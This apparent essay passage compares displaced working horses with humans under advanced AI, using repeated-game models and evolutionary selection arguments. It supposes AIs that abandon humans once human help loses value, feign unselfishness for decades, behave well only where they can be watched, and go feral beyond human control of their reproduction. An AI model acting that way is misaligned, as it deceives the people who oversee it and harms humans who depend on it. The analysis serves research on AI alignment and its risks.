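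The land figures support him. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year. American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. The history also fits his claim about competition. Millions of farmers owned horses and competed with one another, but their competition did not help the horses, because every farmer had the same reason to buy a tractor.

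The farmers who kept working horses already controlled the land. People facing a superintelligence would already own farms and houses, so an AI would first have to buy or take that property. Farmers never had to take land from their horses, so what happened to horses is no evidence that an AI would succeed in taking it from people.

### What a horse had to earn

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example of how a horse can keep its comparative advantage and still be replaced. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or do five ton-miles of haulage, the equivalent of moving one ton five miles. A tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

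A farmer with a horse and a tractor has three acres to plough in a day and rents out any spare capacity for haulage. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has time left for 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time for 30. The horse therefore adds ten ton-miles a day, which is worth a dollar if haulage pays ten cents a ton-mile. If the horse's upkeep is $1.50 a day, the farmer will get rid of it, and comparative advantage is no reason to keep it.

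The cost of feed is probably only part of why working horses stopped being worth keeping. Tractors made feed cheaper, both by raising farm output and by replacing the animals that ate it, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. When readers pointed this out, the essay's author agreed that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's own time, had probably mattered more.

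Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that support this revision. By these estimates, tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours of field work in 1944 compared with the period around 1920, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. Nearly half of the labour saved was therefore work farmers had done for the horse. For human workers, the equivalent is the cost of managing them and checking their work, which cheaper food would not reduce.

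Cheaper feed slowed the horse's decline. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of the tractor. They say this helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, and why farms used both for decades. Similarly, if workers accept lower pay as AI improves, employers could keep them for longer, so steady employment wouldn't prove that human work had kept its value.

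Horses also became less useful because the equipment around them changed. New harvesting machines drew power directly from a tractor's engine and worked better than they did behind a team of horses. One reader of the essay suggests an analogy with office work. If a job consists mostly of talking to colleagues, and AIs replace 99% of them, a person may become worse at the job without losing any ability.

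Finally, manufacturers could increase the supply of engines much faster than breeders could increase the supply of horses. A foal took three years to reach working age. The number of tractors on American farms rose from about one million in 1929 to more than 4.5 million in 1960. If the number of tractors had been fixed, each tractor's time would have stayed valuable, and it would have been profitable to keep many horses for the lighter jobs. Copying an AI is even quicker than building a tractor.

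### Differences that affect the value of work

The most obvious difference between horses and people is that people can learn new jobs. Horses could change jobs too, and many went from pulling coaches to pulling delivery carts, but every job open to them used their muscles. Once engines could replace those muscles cheaply, there was no other work for horses to do. A machine would have to be far more versatile to do the same to people. Retraining is therefore a strong reason to expect human work to outlast any particular invention, but a much weaker one if AI can learn the new jobs too.

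Albrecht, an economist, makes the most careful version of this argument. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which may involve human work. He says human labour would disappear as horse labour did only if no purchase involved human work anywhere in its supply chain. If AI took over 85% of the economy completely, and workers received 30% of what people spent on the rest, such as care for the elderly, surgery and live performance, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending.

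Albrecht's arithmetic is right, but a labour share above zero doesn't distinguish workers from horses, because demand for working horses didn't fall to zero either. Labour now receives around half of national income, so a fall to 4.5% would cut its share by about 91%, slightly more than the 88% fall in the number of horses. Albrecht rightly adds that a small share of a much bigger economy could still be a good income, but the economy would have to grow about elevenfold for workers to earn as much in total as before.

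His evidence that spending will keep going to workers is mostly historical. American industries that buy a lot of software pay 67% of the value they add to workers, while those that buy little pay 55%. This counts against the view that automation always displaces workers. But so far software has needed people to use it, just as railways needed horses at the station.

Better tools are another difference, and possibly a more important one. A horse in 1950 pulled about as much as a horse in 1910, while a person with a new machine can do far more than before. The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* offers a small model of what this is worth, in which an economy can produce things either with people and their equipment or with fully automated equipment:

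$$Y = A_h L^{\alpha} K_h^{1-\alpha} + A_r K_r$$

*Y* is output, *L* is human labour, *K<sub>h</sub>* is the equipment people work with and *K<sub>r</sub>* is the automated equipment. *A<sub>h</sub>* and *A<sub>r</sub>* measure how productive each method is. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as automated equipment improves, they buy less equipment for people to use, and each person produces less.

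With the conventional value of two-thirds for α, wages grow at one and a half times the growth rate of *A<sub>h</sub>*, minus half the growth rate of *A<sub>r</sub>*. In this rough model, wages therefore hold steady if the technology that helps people improves a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2% a year and the second by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

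Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the strongest protection for human work is that people want some services to come from other people. Horses had a similar protection, because a horse race requires horses, and this is largely why millions of them are still alive. Unlike horses, though, human singers and nurses depend on the tastes of their own species.

### Differences in legal and political power

The remaining differences have little to do with what work is worth. They affect what happens to people when it is worth very little.

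Horses owned nothing, so all the benefit of replacing them went to others. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies and could use it to replace lost wages. But most people own too little for this to work without redistribution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally held little more than 5% of wealth in every known society.

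People can also vote for redistribution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Alaska, where voters approved by two to one a fund for part of the state's oil revenue. In 2014 the fund paid $1,884 to each eligible resident, whether or not they worked. Voters can also restrict machines, and they can revolt if governments ignore them. Horses had only human allies, such as the Horse Association of America, which blamed tractors for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s but failed to stop the switch to tractors.

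Owners also controlled whether horses bred, so when demand for horses' work fell, owners didn't replace the ones that died and the population shrank. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a collapse in the value of their work would first reduce their pay and employment. The graph of horse numbers that often accompanies the analogy is therefore misleading about what would happen to people, unless they also lost control of their own lives.

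These large differences are the best reason to doubt that people whose work lost its value would share the horses' fate. But property and voting rights protect people only while someone enforces them, and it is unclear whether AIs or governments would keep doing so for people whose work they no longer needed.

The history of working horses is good evidence about the demand for labour, but it provides almost none about whether a party that benefits from reciprocity would abandon it, because horses never had an agreement for anyone to break. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that they never chose to trade with their owners and, unlike Ricardo's traders, could not opt out. A farmer fed his horse to keep it working, just as he later fuelled his tractor. He didn't expect the horse to remember the hay and pull harder next season, and he had no reputation among horses to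 protect.

Some farmers kept old horses after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode, quoted in *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, attribute this partly to the bond people felt with their animals. In 1940, the number of horses and mules killed in federally inspected slaughterhouses was 6% of that year's fall in the number of these animals on farms. By 1956 it was 49%, according to Csorba, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

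## How small can the human contribution become before reciprocity fails?

The theory of repeated games can show when a partner would gain by breaking an agreement. The history of horses can't show this, because horses had no agreement with their owners. For a simple exchange of favours, the theory gives an exact threshold, which rises, sometimes a lot, if the parties make mistakes or have better partners available.

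### The smallest return that keeps an AI helping

Suppose an AI and a human help each other once per round. The AI loses *c* by helping and gains *b* from the human's help. The discount factor *d*, a number between zero and one, is what one unit in the next round is worth to the AI now. It is lower if the AI is impatient or if the relationship might end before then. Both follow a strategy called Grim, in which each helps until the other refuses once and then never helps again.

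As with the two farmers, refusing saves the AI *c* once but costs it a net gain of *b* − *c* in every later round. A selfish AI keeps helping only if the discounted sum of those later gains is at least as large as the saving:

$$c \le \frac{d\,(b-c)}{1-d}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad c \le d\,b$$

If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.95, *b* must be at least about 1.05. If *b* is 1.10, the AI would save 1 by refusing but lose future gains worth 1.90. If *b* is 1.04, the future gains are worth only 0.76, so it refuses. The human has a similar condition, which he meets easily if the AI's help is worth far more to him than his own help costs him. But his eagerness to continue gives him no leverage, because the only penalty he can impose in this game is to stop helping, and that penalty shrinks along with his contribution.

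The 1.05 is a best case, because under Grim a single mistake or misunderstanding ends the relationship permanently. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, simulated players who occasionally refuse by accident. Grim couldn't sustain cooperation among them, but a more forgiving strategy called win-stay lose-shift could. Under this strategy, when one side refuses, both withhold help for one round and then start again. The AI therefore loses only one round of cooperation by refusing, so *c* can be no more than *d*(*b* − *c*). With the same numbers, the human's help must be worth at least 2.05, nearly twice as much as under Grim. A longer punishment would lower the threshold towards 1.05, but each accident would then stop cooperation for longer.

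All of this assumes that the AI either helps fully or not at all. If it can help partially, the exchange can continue when *b* falls. Under Grim, an AI that gets help worth 0.50 a round would still sacrifice up to 0.475 a round to help the human. If both sides expect *b* to shrink by 5% every round, the decline works like a second discount factor, and the AI would sacrifice up to about 90% of *b* instead of 95%. Even a little help from a fast AI could matter a great deal to the human.

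A shrinking contribution ends cooperation only if some part of the AI's cost, most likely the transaction cost, doesn't shrink with it. If the transaction cost is 0.10 a round, the AI loses by taking part once the value of the human's contribution, *b*, falls below 0.10, however little the AI gives in return.

### When both sides can see the end coming

A fixed cost of this kind also means that there is a last date on which cooperation is worthwhile. If both sides know that date, cooperation can end much earlier, a result game theorists call unravelling. Suppose everyone knows that human help will be worth having for exactly ten more years. In the tenth year the AI has no future gains to lose, so it refuses to help. The human expects this and refuses too. Both sides then refuse in the ninth year as well, because there is no cooperation in the tenth year for them to lose. The same reasoning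 applies to every earlier year, so cooperation never starts, although both sides could have gained from it for a decade.

People rarely behave this way in experiments, even when they know how many rounds they will play. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperating can be rational if a player is slightly unsure about the other player. In their game, each player gets 1 in a round where both help and 0 in a round where neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets *S*, which is negative, and the other gets *T*, which is more than 1. One player thinks there is a small probability *q* that the other always plays tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

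This doubt gives a selfish player a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he refuses without provocation, he reveals that he is selfish, and cooperation ends at once. Kreps and colleagues proved that, leaving aside equilibria that the players could jointly improve on, nobody refuses while more than this many rounds remain:

$$1+\frac{2T-4S+2q}{q}$$

The number doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough relationship the players cooperate nearly all the time.

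How long cooperation is guaranteed to last depends on how much it is worth. Suppose each side gives up 1 to help the other, and the doubt is 1%. If help is worth 2 to the recipient, the formula guarantees cooperation until 803 rounds before the end. If help is worth only 1.05, each side gains just 0.05 from a round of mutual help, the temptation to refuse is 21 times that gain, and the guarantee runs out about 12,200 rounds before the end. With one exchange a day, that is 33 years before the end instead of about two. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than guaranteed, but the same doubt probably protects a barely useful partner less than a very useful one.

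Cooperation can survive even when the human knows that the AI is selfish, as long as the AI isn't sure that he knows. The AI then keeps pretending to be unselfish, and the human plays along because he gains too. But if it is common knowledge that the AI is purely selfish, both refuse to cooperate from the start, even if the human might enjoy returning favours. If each side thinks the other might enjoy returning favours, they may cooperate, but only if each expects the other to.

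A selfish player in this model imitates tit-for-tat perfectly until near the end, so his partner's estimate of *q* doesn't change before then. Likewise, an AI could return favours reliably for decades without giving any evidence about what it would do once the human stopped being useful.

Uncertainty about the date also helps. If there is always a 10% chance that human help will have become worthless by the next round, the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and *b* must be at least 1.17 instead of 1.05. At 50% it must be at least 2.11. Cooperation becomes harder but doesn't unravel, because no round is certain to be the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves something stronger, that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else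 knows it, and so on.)

Nobody knows when, or whether, human work will lose its value, so that prospect is unlikely to end cooperation decades in advance. It's more plausible that an AI would stop helping shortly before humans became useless, when the date had become easier to predict.

Evidence on how players behave near a known end is consistent with this. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first. Neither result is much evidence of how an AI would behave if it reasoned about the end more consistently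 than people do. Such an AI might stop cooperating sooner, unless it also had doubts about its partner.

### Losing the partnership to a better partner

So far the AI's outside option has been to do without help. Suppose instead that it can keep only one partnership going at a time, and that its best alternative partner would give it a net gain of *v* per round. The AI could refuse to help the human, enjoy his help for one last round, and switch to the other partner in the next. It stays only if

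$$b \ge \frac{c}{d} + v$$

Suppose another AI would return 3 for help that costs 1, so *v* is 2. The human's help must now be worth 3.05. If it is worth 1.50, he loses the partnership, even though the AI was gaining 0.50 from it every round. Asking for less wouldn't save it, because even if he worked for nothing, the AI would gain 1.50 a round from him, which is less than the 2 it would gain from the other AI.

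This result depends on the AI having limited capacity. An AI that can start another copy of itself can help both partners, provided that *c* includes the chips and electricity for the extra copy. Cheap copying lowers the price of human work, but it could also keep humans from being crowded out of partnerships. If chips are scarce, the human again competes with everyone else who could use them.

Biologists have studied the same problem in other species. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, argued that supply and demand determine how partner choice affects cooperation. A website also called *Biological Markets* uses the term for any interaction in which different classes of organisms trade goods, such as food or shelter, or services, such as protection or pollination. When one class becomes more plentiful, its members are expected to get less in return for what they offer.

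Models of two isolated players leave out how easily a partner can be replaced. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish but would rather eat their mucus. A larger fish that is bitten for its mucus can swim away, but this deters the cleaner only if no other fish is waiting to be cleaned.

In experiments published in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues measured how soybean plants treat a partner that contributes too little. Soybean roots house bacteria called rhizobia, which convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use and get food in return. The researchers replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that the bacteria had almost no nitrogen to convert. These bacteria reproduced only about half as much as bacteria in normal air, possibly because the plant cut their oxygen supply.

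The researchers had made it impossible for the bacteria in this experiment to contribute, and the plant penalised them anyway. An AI that responded only to what it received would likewise treat a human who couldn't contribute the same as one who chose not to. The title of Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019), *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, suggests that people can make a similar mistake when they don't know how much others have to give. An AI that understood why the human had stopped contributing could make an exception for him, but a selfish AI would have no reason to.

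### How much inequality cooperation can survive

The partners so far have differed only in how much their help is worth. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues let players differ in two ways. In every round each player gets an income and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution grows by a factor called the contributor's productivity, and all the players then share the pot equally. With two players, incomes *e*₁ and *e*₂, and productivities *r*₁ and *r*₂ between 1 and 2, player 1 will keep contributing everything only if

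$$d\,\frac{r_2 e_2}{2} \ge \left(1-\frac{r_1}{2}\right)e_1$$

and player 2 has the same condition with the numbers swapped. This is the earlier condition, *c* ≤ *db*, in another form. Player 1's benefit is half of what player 2's contribution grows into, and player 1's cost is the part of the contribution that doesn't come back from the pot. Hauser and colleagues also prove that if any strategy can sustain full cooperation in games like this, Grim can, so no cleverer threat would allow more inequality.

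The condition shows how unequal incomes can become before cooperation fails. If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and *d* is close to 1, Grim can sustain cooperation until one player has 80% of the income. Win-stay lose-shift, which copes better with mistakes, can do so only up to 67%. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer player's is 1.3, the limit under Grim rises to 93%. But there is always some limit below 100%, beyond which the poorer player has too little to withhold to keep the richer player cooperating.

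To test the theory, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them at random. Each pair shared an income of 100 tokens a round for at least 20 rounds, and after that each round had a 50% chance of being the last. The surplus in the table is a pair's total earnings minus its income.

| Treatment | Incomes | Productivities | Share of income contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
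| Equal players | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal incomes | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Richer player less productive | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Cooperation survived a threefold difference in income when the richer player was also more productive, but fell sharply when the richer player was equally or less productive. Even in the worst treatment, people contributed almost half their income, although the theory implies that full cooperation was impossible there.

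The treatment that went best is a misleading model for a rich, highly productive AI dealing with a poor, unproductive human, even though the two situations look alike. In that treatment, a token from the productive player grew to 1.9 tokens, and she got half of that back, so contributing it cost her only 0.05. She hardly needed the other player's help to make contributing worthwhile. An AI might be in her position if it helped to build a flood barrier that also protected its own data centre. But if it repaired a human's roof, it would get nothing back from its own work, and the human's return would have to cover the whole cost. The differences in ability that people expect between humans and very capable AI are also much larger than any the experiment tested.

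One of the paper's theoretical examples seems even more encouraging. Three players have productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and the chance of another round is only 30%. Full cooperation is impossible if they have equal incomes, but possible if the most productive player gets four-fifths of the income, the second one-fifth, and the least productive nothing. The third player then contributes nothing but still receives a third of the pot. If the chance of another round is 50%, equal incomes can also sustain cooperation, but all three players, including the one with no income, earn more under the unequal arrangement (0.87 each instead of 0.61).

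That third player is in much the same position as a human whose work is worthless. It does well only because the rules of the game give everyone an equal share and don't let the other two exclude a player who contributes nothing. Humans might benefit in this way from things that AIs would provide for themselves and couldn't easily keep from others, such as protection from an asteroid, but food, housing and medicine are easy to withhold.

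How people judged a fair contribution also mattered. When the richer player was more productive, most richer players matched the share of income that their partner gave, even though that meant giving three times as many tokens. When the richer player was less productive, many matched only the number of tokens. In 12.4% of rounds in that treatment, both players gave 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. An AI could be satisfied with very little from humans if it judged them by the share they gave, rather than by the number of tokens. But a selfish AI would have no reason to judge them by share.

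### Would an AI's reputation protect humans?

Indirect reciprocity might keep an AI helping a human whose own help is worth nothing to it. Suppose the AI's dealings with other AIs are worth *W* to it each round, and there is a probability *p* that they would cut it off permanently if it abandoned the human. It then keeps helping if

$$c \le d\,(b + pW)$$

With *b* at zero, *c* at 1 and *W* at 20, a chance *p* of just over 5% is enough. Reputation could therefore be a powerful protection if *p* is above zero, because an AI's dealings with other AIs would probably be worth far more to it than the cost of helping one human.

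An AI that declined to make new agreements with humans who had nothing to offer might not lose the trust of other AIs, because they would care mainly about their own treatment and might already assume that it wanted something in return for its help. Similarly, a builder who stops working for a customer who can no longer pay doesn't lose the trust of customers who can, unless he takes a deposit and disappears. Other AIs would have more reason to worry if the AI broke an old promise to a human.

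So concern for its reputation is more likely to make an AI keep its existing promises to humans than offer them new help. People could try working for AIs now in exchange for support later, much as employees earn a pension. Other AIs might then care whether the promise was kept even after the human stopped being useful, particularly if they expected to become obsolete too. The promise would have to be public and clear enough for them to tell whether the AI had broken it.

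AIs might also shun anyone who abandoned a human only because they expected to be shunned themselves if they didn't. Such a custom could sustain itself, but so could a custom of ignoring how AIs treat humans. Kreps and colleagues note that endlessly repeated games can have a very wide range of equilibria, and the theory gives no reason to expect one that protects humans. An AI that shunned a valuable partner for abandoning a human would also lose its own gains from the partnership.

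Reputation also depends on others finding out how an agent behaved. Hendrycks imagines companies that loosen an AI's instructions from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI that helped humans only for its reputation would likewise treat them well only where others could see or check.

The third parties most likely to care are other humans. People's work probably wouldn't all lose its value at once. If translators became useless to AIs years before surgeons did, an AI that mistreated translators might lose the cooperation of surgeons, who would have reason to expect the same treatment later. This could protect the translators as long as the AI still wanted help from enough surgeons. But each group that became useless would leave fewer people able to punish the AI, and the last group would have nobody useful left to defend it.

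## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help humans?

Selection can make helpful behaviour spread or die out among AIs even if no AI compares what it gives up by helping with what it expects in return. The repeated-game condition describes an AI that does make this comparison. Suppose a company runs two AI agents, and one of them spends part of its time giving free advice to strangers. The company uses each agent's earnings to run more copies of that agent. If the other agent earns more because it gives no free advice, free advice will become rarer. If the strangers return with enough paid work that the advising agent earns more, free advice will become more common.

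Natural selection only requires that individuals differ, that some of the differences affect how many copies they leave, and that the copies resemble the originals. AI models meet these conditions at least loosely. Developers train many variants, customers prefer some of them, and companies run more copies of the popular ones and build later models from them. Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfish AIs on this process.

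### Kin and group selection

Biologists have two well-known explanations of altruism that don't depend on anyone returning a favour. One is kin selection, in which a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because they often carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads if the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by relatedness, is greater than the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that makes an animal lose one offspring can spread if its help gives a sibling more than two extra offspring.

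Hendrycks expects kin selection to work against humans, because keeping people alive doesn't propagate an AI's own information. AIs would have far more in common with one another than with humans, so selection could make them nepotistic. He points out that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat people the way people treat cows. He reverses Hamilton's rule, writing that the cost-to-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness when it must be smaller, but this doesn't change his conclusion.

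The other explanation is group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. Hendrycks thinks this would also make AIs loyal to each other and hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are. A group of AIs and humans would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans added something of value. A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that group selection could be stronger among AIs than among animals. AIs might be able to identify altruists by reading each other's source code and keep everyone else out, but humans couldn't prove their altruism this way because they have no source code.

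These arguments give good reasons not to rely on kinship or group loyalty. They don't show that selection would favour AIs that neglect humans, because that depends on who decides which AIs get copied.

### Breeding and running wild

The economist Tyler Cowen raised this objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen wanted a model that included two features. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to be pleasing, at least at first. Second, people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

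The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant, but they argue that it determines whether the result is selfish. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control.

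By this definition, AIs were still domesticated when the paper was written, because GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that AIs now do more of the work of developing new models, though people still decide which ones to release.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AIs. But they doubt that commercial competition by itself would make AIs selfish. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became safer despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

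The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because passengers are themselves harmed in a crash, while a firm that buys an AI agent may profit when the agent misleads somebody else. The firm would then choose agents for behaviour that the rest of society wants to eliminate. Regulation and liability would have to provide the incentives that customers don't, as they partly did for aviation.

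Consumers also select among AIs by choosing which ones to pay for. After their work had lost its value, people could keep doing this only if they had other income, such as dividends or public benefits. If AIs came to do most of the buying, an AI's success might depend very little on whether it pleased humans.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if they went feral and competed to reproduce without human supervision. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since drawn much the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. They add that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

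### A market that can't quite see what it is buying

Boudry and Friederich also consider AIs that become slightly more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing, but they know of no compelling reason to expect this. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) offers a possible reason, using the kind of formal model Cowen had asked for.

Ely and Szentes model an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. But a machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it starts making consumer goods. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one copy to replace itself, and the rest of its output goes to people. Ely and Szentes ask what happens if an error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one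 copy.

If buyers can identify the faulty software exactly, the machines that carry it can have a price of zero, so firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to spread. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made, the efficient economy is unstable, however accurate the measure. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

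This happens because a small fault is hard to detect. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies will give a suspicious reading, above 1.1, only 0.5% of the time. Even if people destroy all of a machine's copies whenever that happens, the number of such machines still grows by about 0.5% per generation and doubles in around 140 generations.

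The proof requires the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same fault would give a suspicious reading 5% of the time, and destroying the copies would be enough to eliminate it. People in the model also cannot modify the software. Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), welcomed the paper but suggested allowing for better contracts and for costs that rise as machines multiply. Ely and Szentes make a convincing case that small faults can go undetected in a market. Their economy with no human consumption is much less convincing as a forecast, because people would presumably intervene before everyone starved.

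### Helping humans as insurance

The humans in Lo and Zhao's model have a more useful role, choosing which AIs to rescue. The model starts from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines' existence would depend on ours.

The individual in Lo and Zhao's model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited pattern of behaviour, such as those of one company's model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. Lo and Zhao call an instance self-directed if it spends everything it earns in each cycle on creating more instances, and aligned if it gives up a fraction *c* of those earnings to provide a service to humans.

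In a normal cycle, self-directed instances multiply faster than aligned ones. But the instances of a lineage share model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data centres and suppliers, so one failure can stop all of them at once. Such a failure happens with probability *p* in each cycle. Afterwards, humans restore aligned instances with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*. Humans make no mistakes when *s* is 1 and do no better than chance when it is 0.5. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its instances without human help.

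Helping humans therefore works like insurance. A lineage gives up a few resources in every normal cycle and benefits after a failure. The table compares three lineages over nine normal cycles and one failure. It assumes that helping uses a fifth of an instance's resources, humans target their rescues with 90% accuracy, each rescue restores one instance, and lineages can't restore themselves.

| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal cycle, compared with no helpers | Share restored after a failure | Final size, compared with no helpers |
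|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 39% | 92% | 41% | 1.98 |
| All | 80% | 90% | 1.21 |

The mixed lineage ends up about twice as large as the selfish one and much larger than the one that always helps, which insures itself more than it needs to.

Lo and Zhao's Corollary 2 gives the share of aligned instances that selection favours when humans offer restoration but no rewards in normal times:

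$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

Here *h<sub>A</sub>* is the lineage's capacity to restore its own instances and *h<sub>H</sub>* is the human capacity to restore them, both per instance. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5. The favoured share is zero if the result is below zero, and one if the result is above one.

The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of the insurance, which is larger when failures are more common and when helping takes fewer resources. The second, leakage, is the protection that self-directed instances get without helping humans, because humans restore some of them by mistake. The third, substitution, reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human restoration less valuable.

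In the example, subtracting leakage of about 0.11 from the hedge of 0.5 gives the favoured share of 0.39. If the lineage's capacity to restore itself is 0.3 of the human capacity, substitution subtracts another 0.34 and the share falls to 0.05. Once the lineage's capacity exceeds about 0.34 of the human capacity, selection favours no helping. AIs could therefore stop helping humans while humans were still about three times as good as the AIs at restoring the lineage.

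Accuracy matters just as much. In the example, selection favours any helping only if humans target with at least 74% accuracy, even when the lineage can't restore itself. At a self-restoration capacity of 0.3, they need 88%.

### Why dependence isn't enough

Butler's suggestion fails in this model if humans don't discriminate between lineages that help them and lineages that don't. Suppose one lineage pays for a vaccination programme that keeps power engineers healthy. The engineers then keep the electricity on for every data centre, including those of lineages that paid nothing. All the lineages gain from the programme, but the one that paid has less left to spend on new instances. At a targeting accuracy of 0.5, selection favours not helping humans, however much AIs need them.

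Selection among AI lineages depends on how much more help humans give to AIs that help them than to AIs that don't. In a repeated game, by contrast, a selfish AI considers whether a human's help is worth what the AI gives up to get it.

Humans can also reward aligned instances in normal cycles with data, hardware or money. The size of this reward, *B*, is measured as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings. Selection favours helping all the time if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.2, a reward of a quarter of normal earnings is enough.

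Lo and Zhao point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. This is a good reply to Hendrycks on kin selection, because selection can favour AIs that help humans without being related to them, provided that humans direct enough of their resources to those AIs.

Rewards could go on favouring helpful AIs even after machines had taken over the repair work, as long as people controlled the computers and money.

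### How AIs could outgrow human help

If rewards are too small to offset the losses from helping, the outcome depends on how well AIs can restore themselves compared with how well humans can restore them. This ratio could rise in two ways.

A lineage could spend resources on its own repair systems. In the example, each unit spent on helping humans brings four extra units of restoration after a failure. Selection favours spending nothing on self-repair until a unit spent on it restores more than four units, and then favours moving the entire insurance budget from helping humans to self-repair. A small technical improvement could so abruptly end all helping.

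Growth in the AI population could also reduce the favoured share. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, and self-restoration starts at a tenth of human capacity, where the favoured share is about 0.28. If the number of instances quadruples, each can expect a quarter as much help from humans. Self-restoration then rises to 0.4 of human capacity and the favoured share falls to zero, even though neither AIs nor humans have changed in their ability to make repairs.

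How long this lasts depends on whether AIs can keep multiplying without humans. If they can't, failures eventually reduce their numbers until human help matters again. Some kinds of help can also reach more AIs without each getting less. A software patch can repair a million instances as easily as a thousand, and Lo and Zhao don't assume that human capacity is fixed when they consider such repairs.

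### Who would do the targeting?

Someone also has to find out which AIs helped humans. This takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to people who didn't make that effort. A person who buys the cheapest AI service without checking how it treats people still gains if other buyers do check and their choices make AIs more helpful. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and people tend to contribute too little to public goods.

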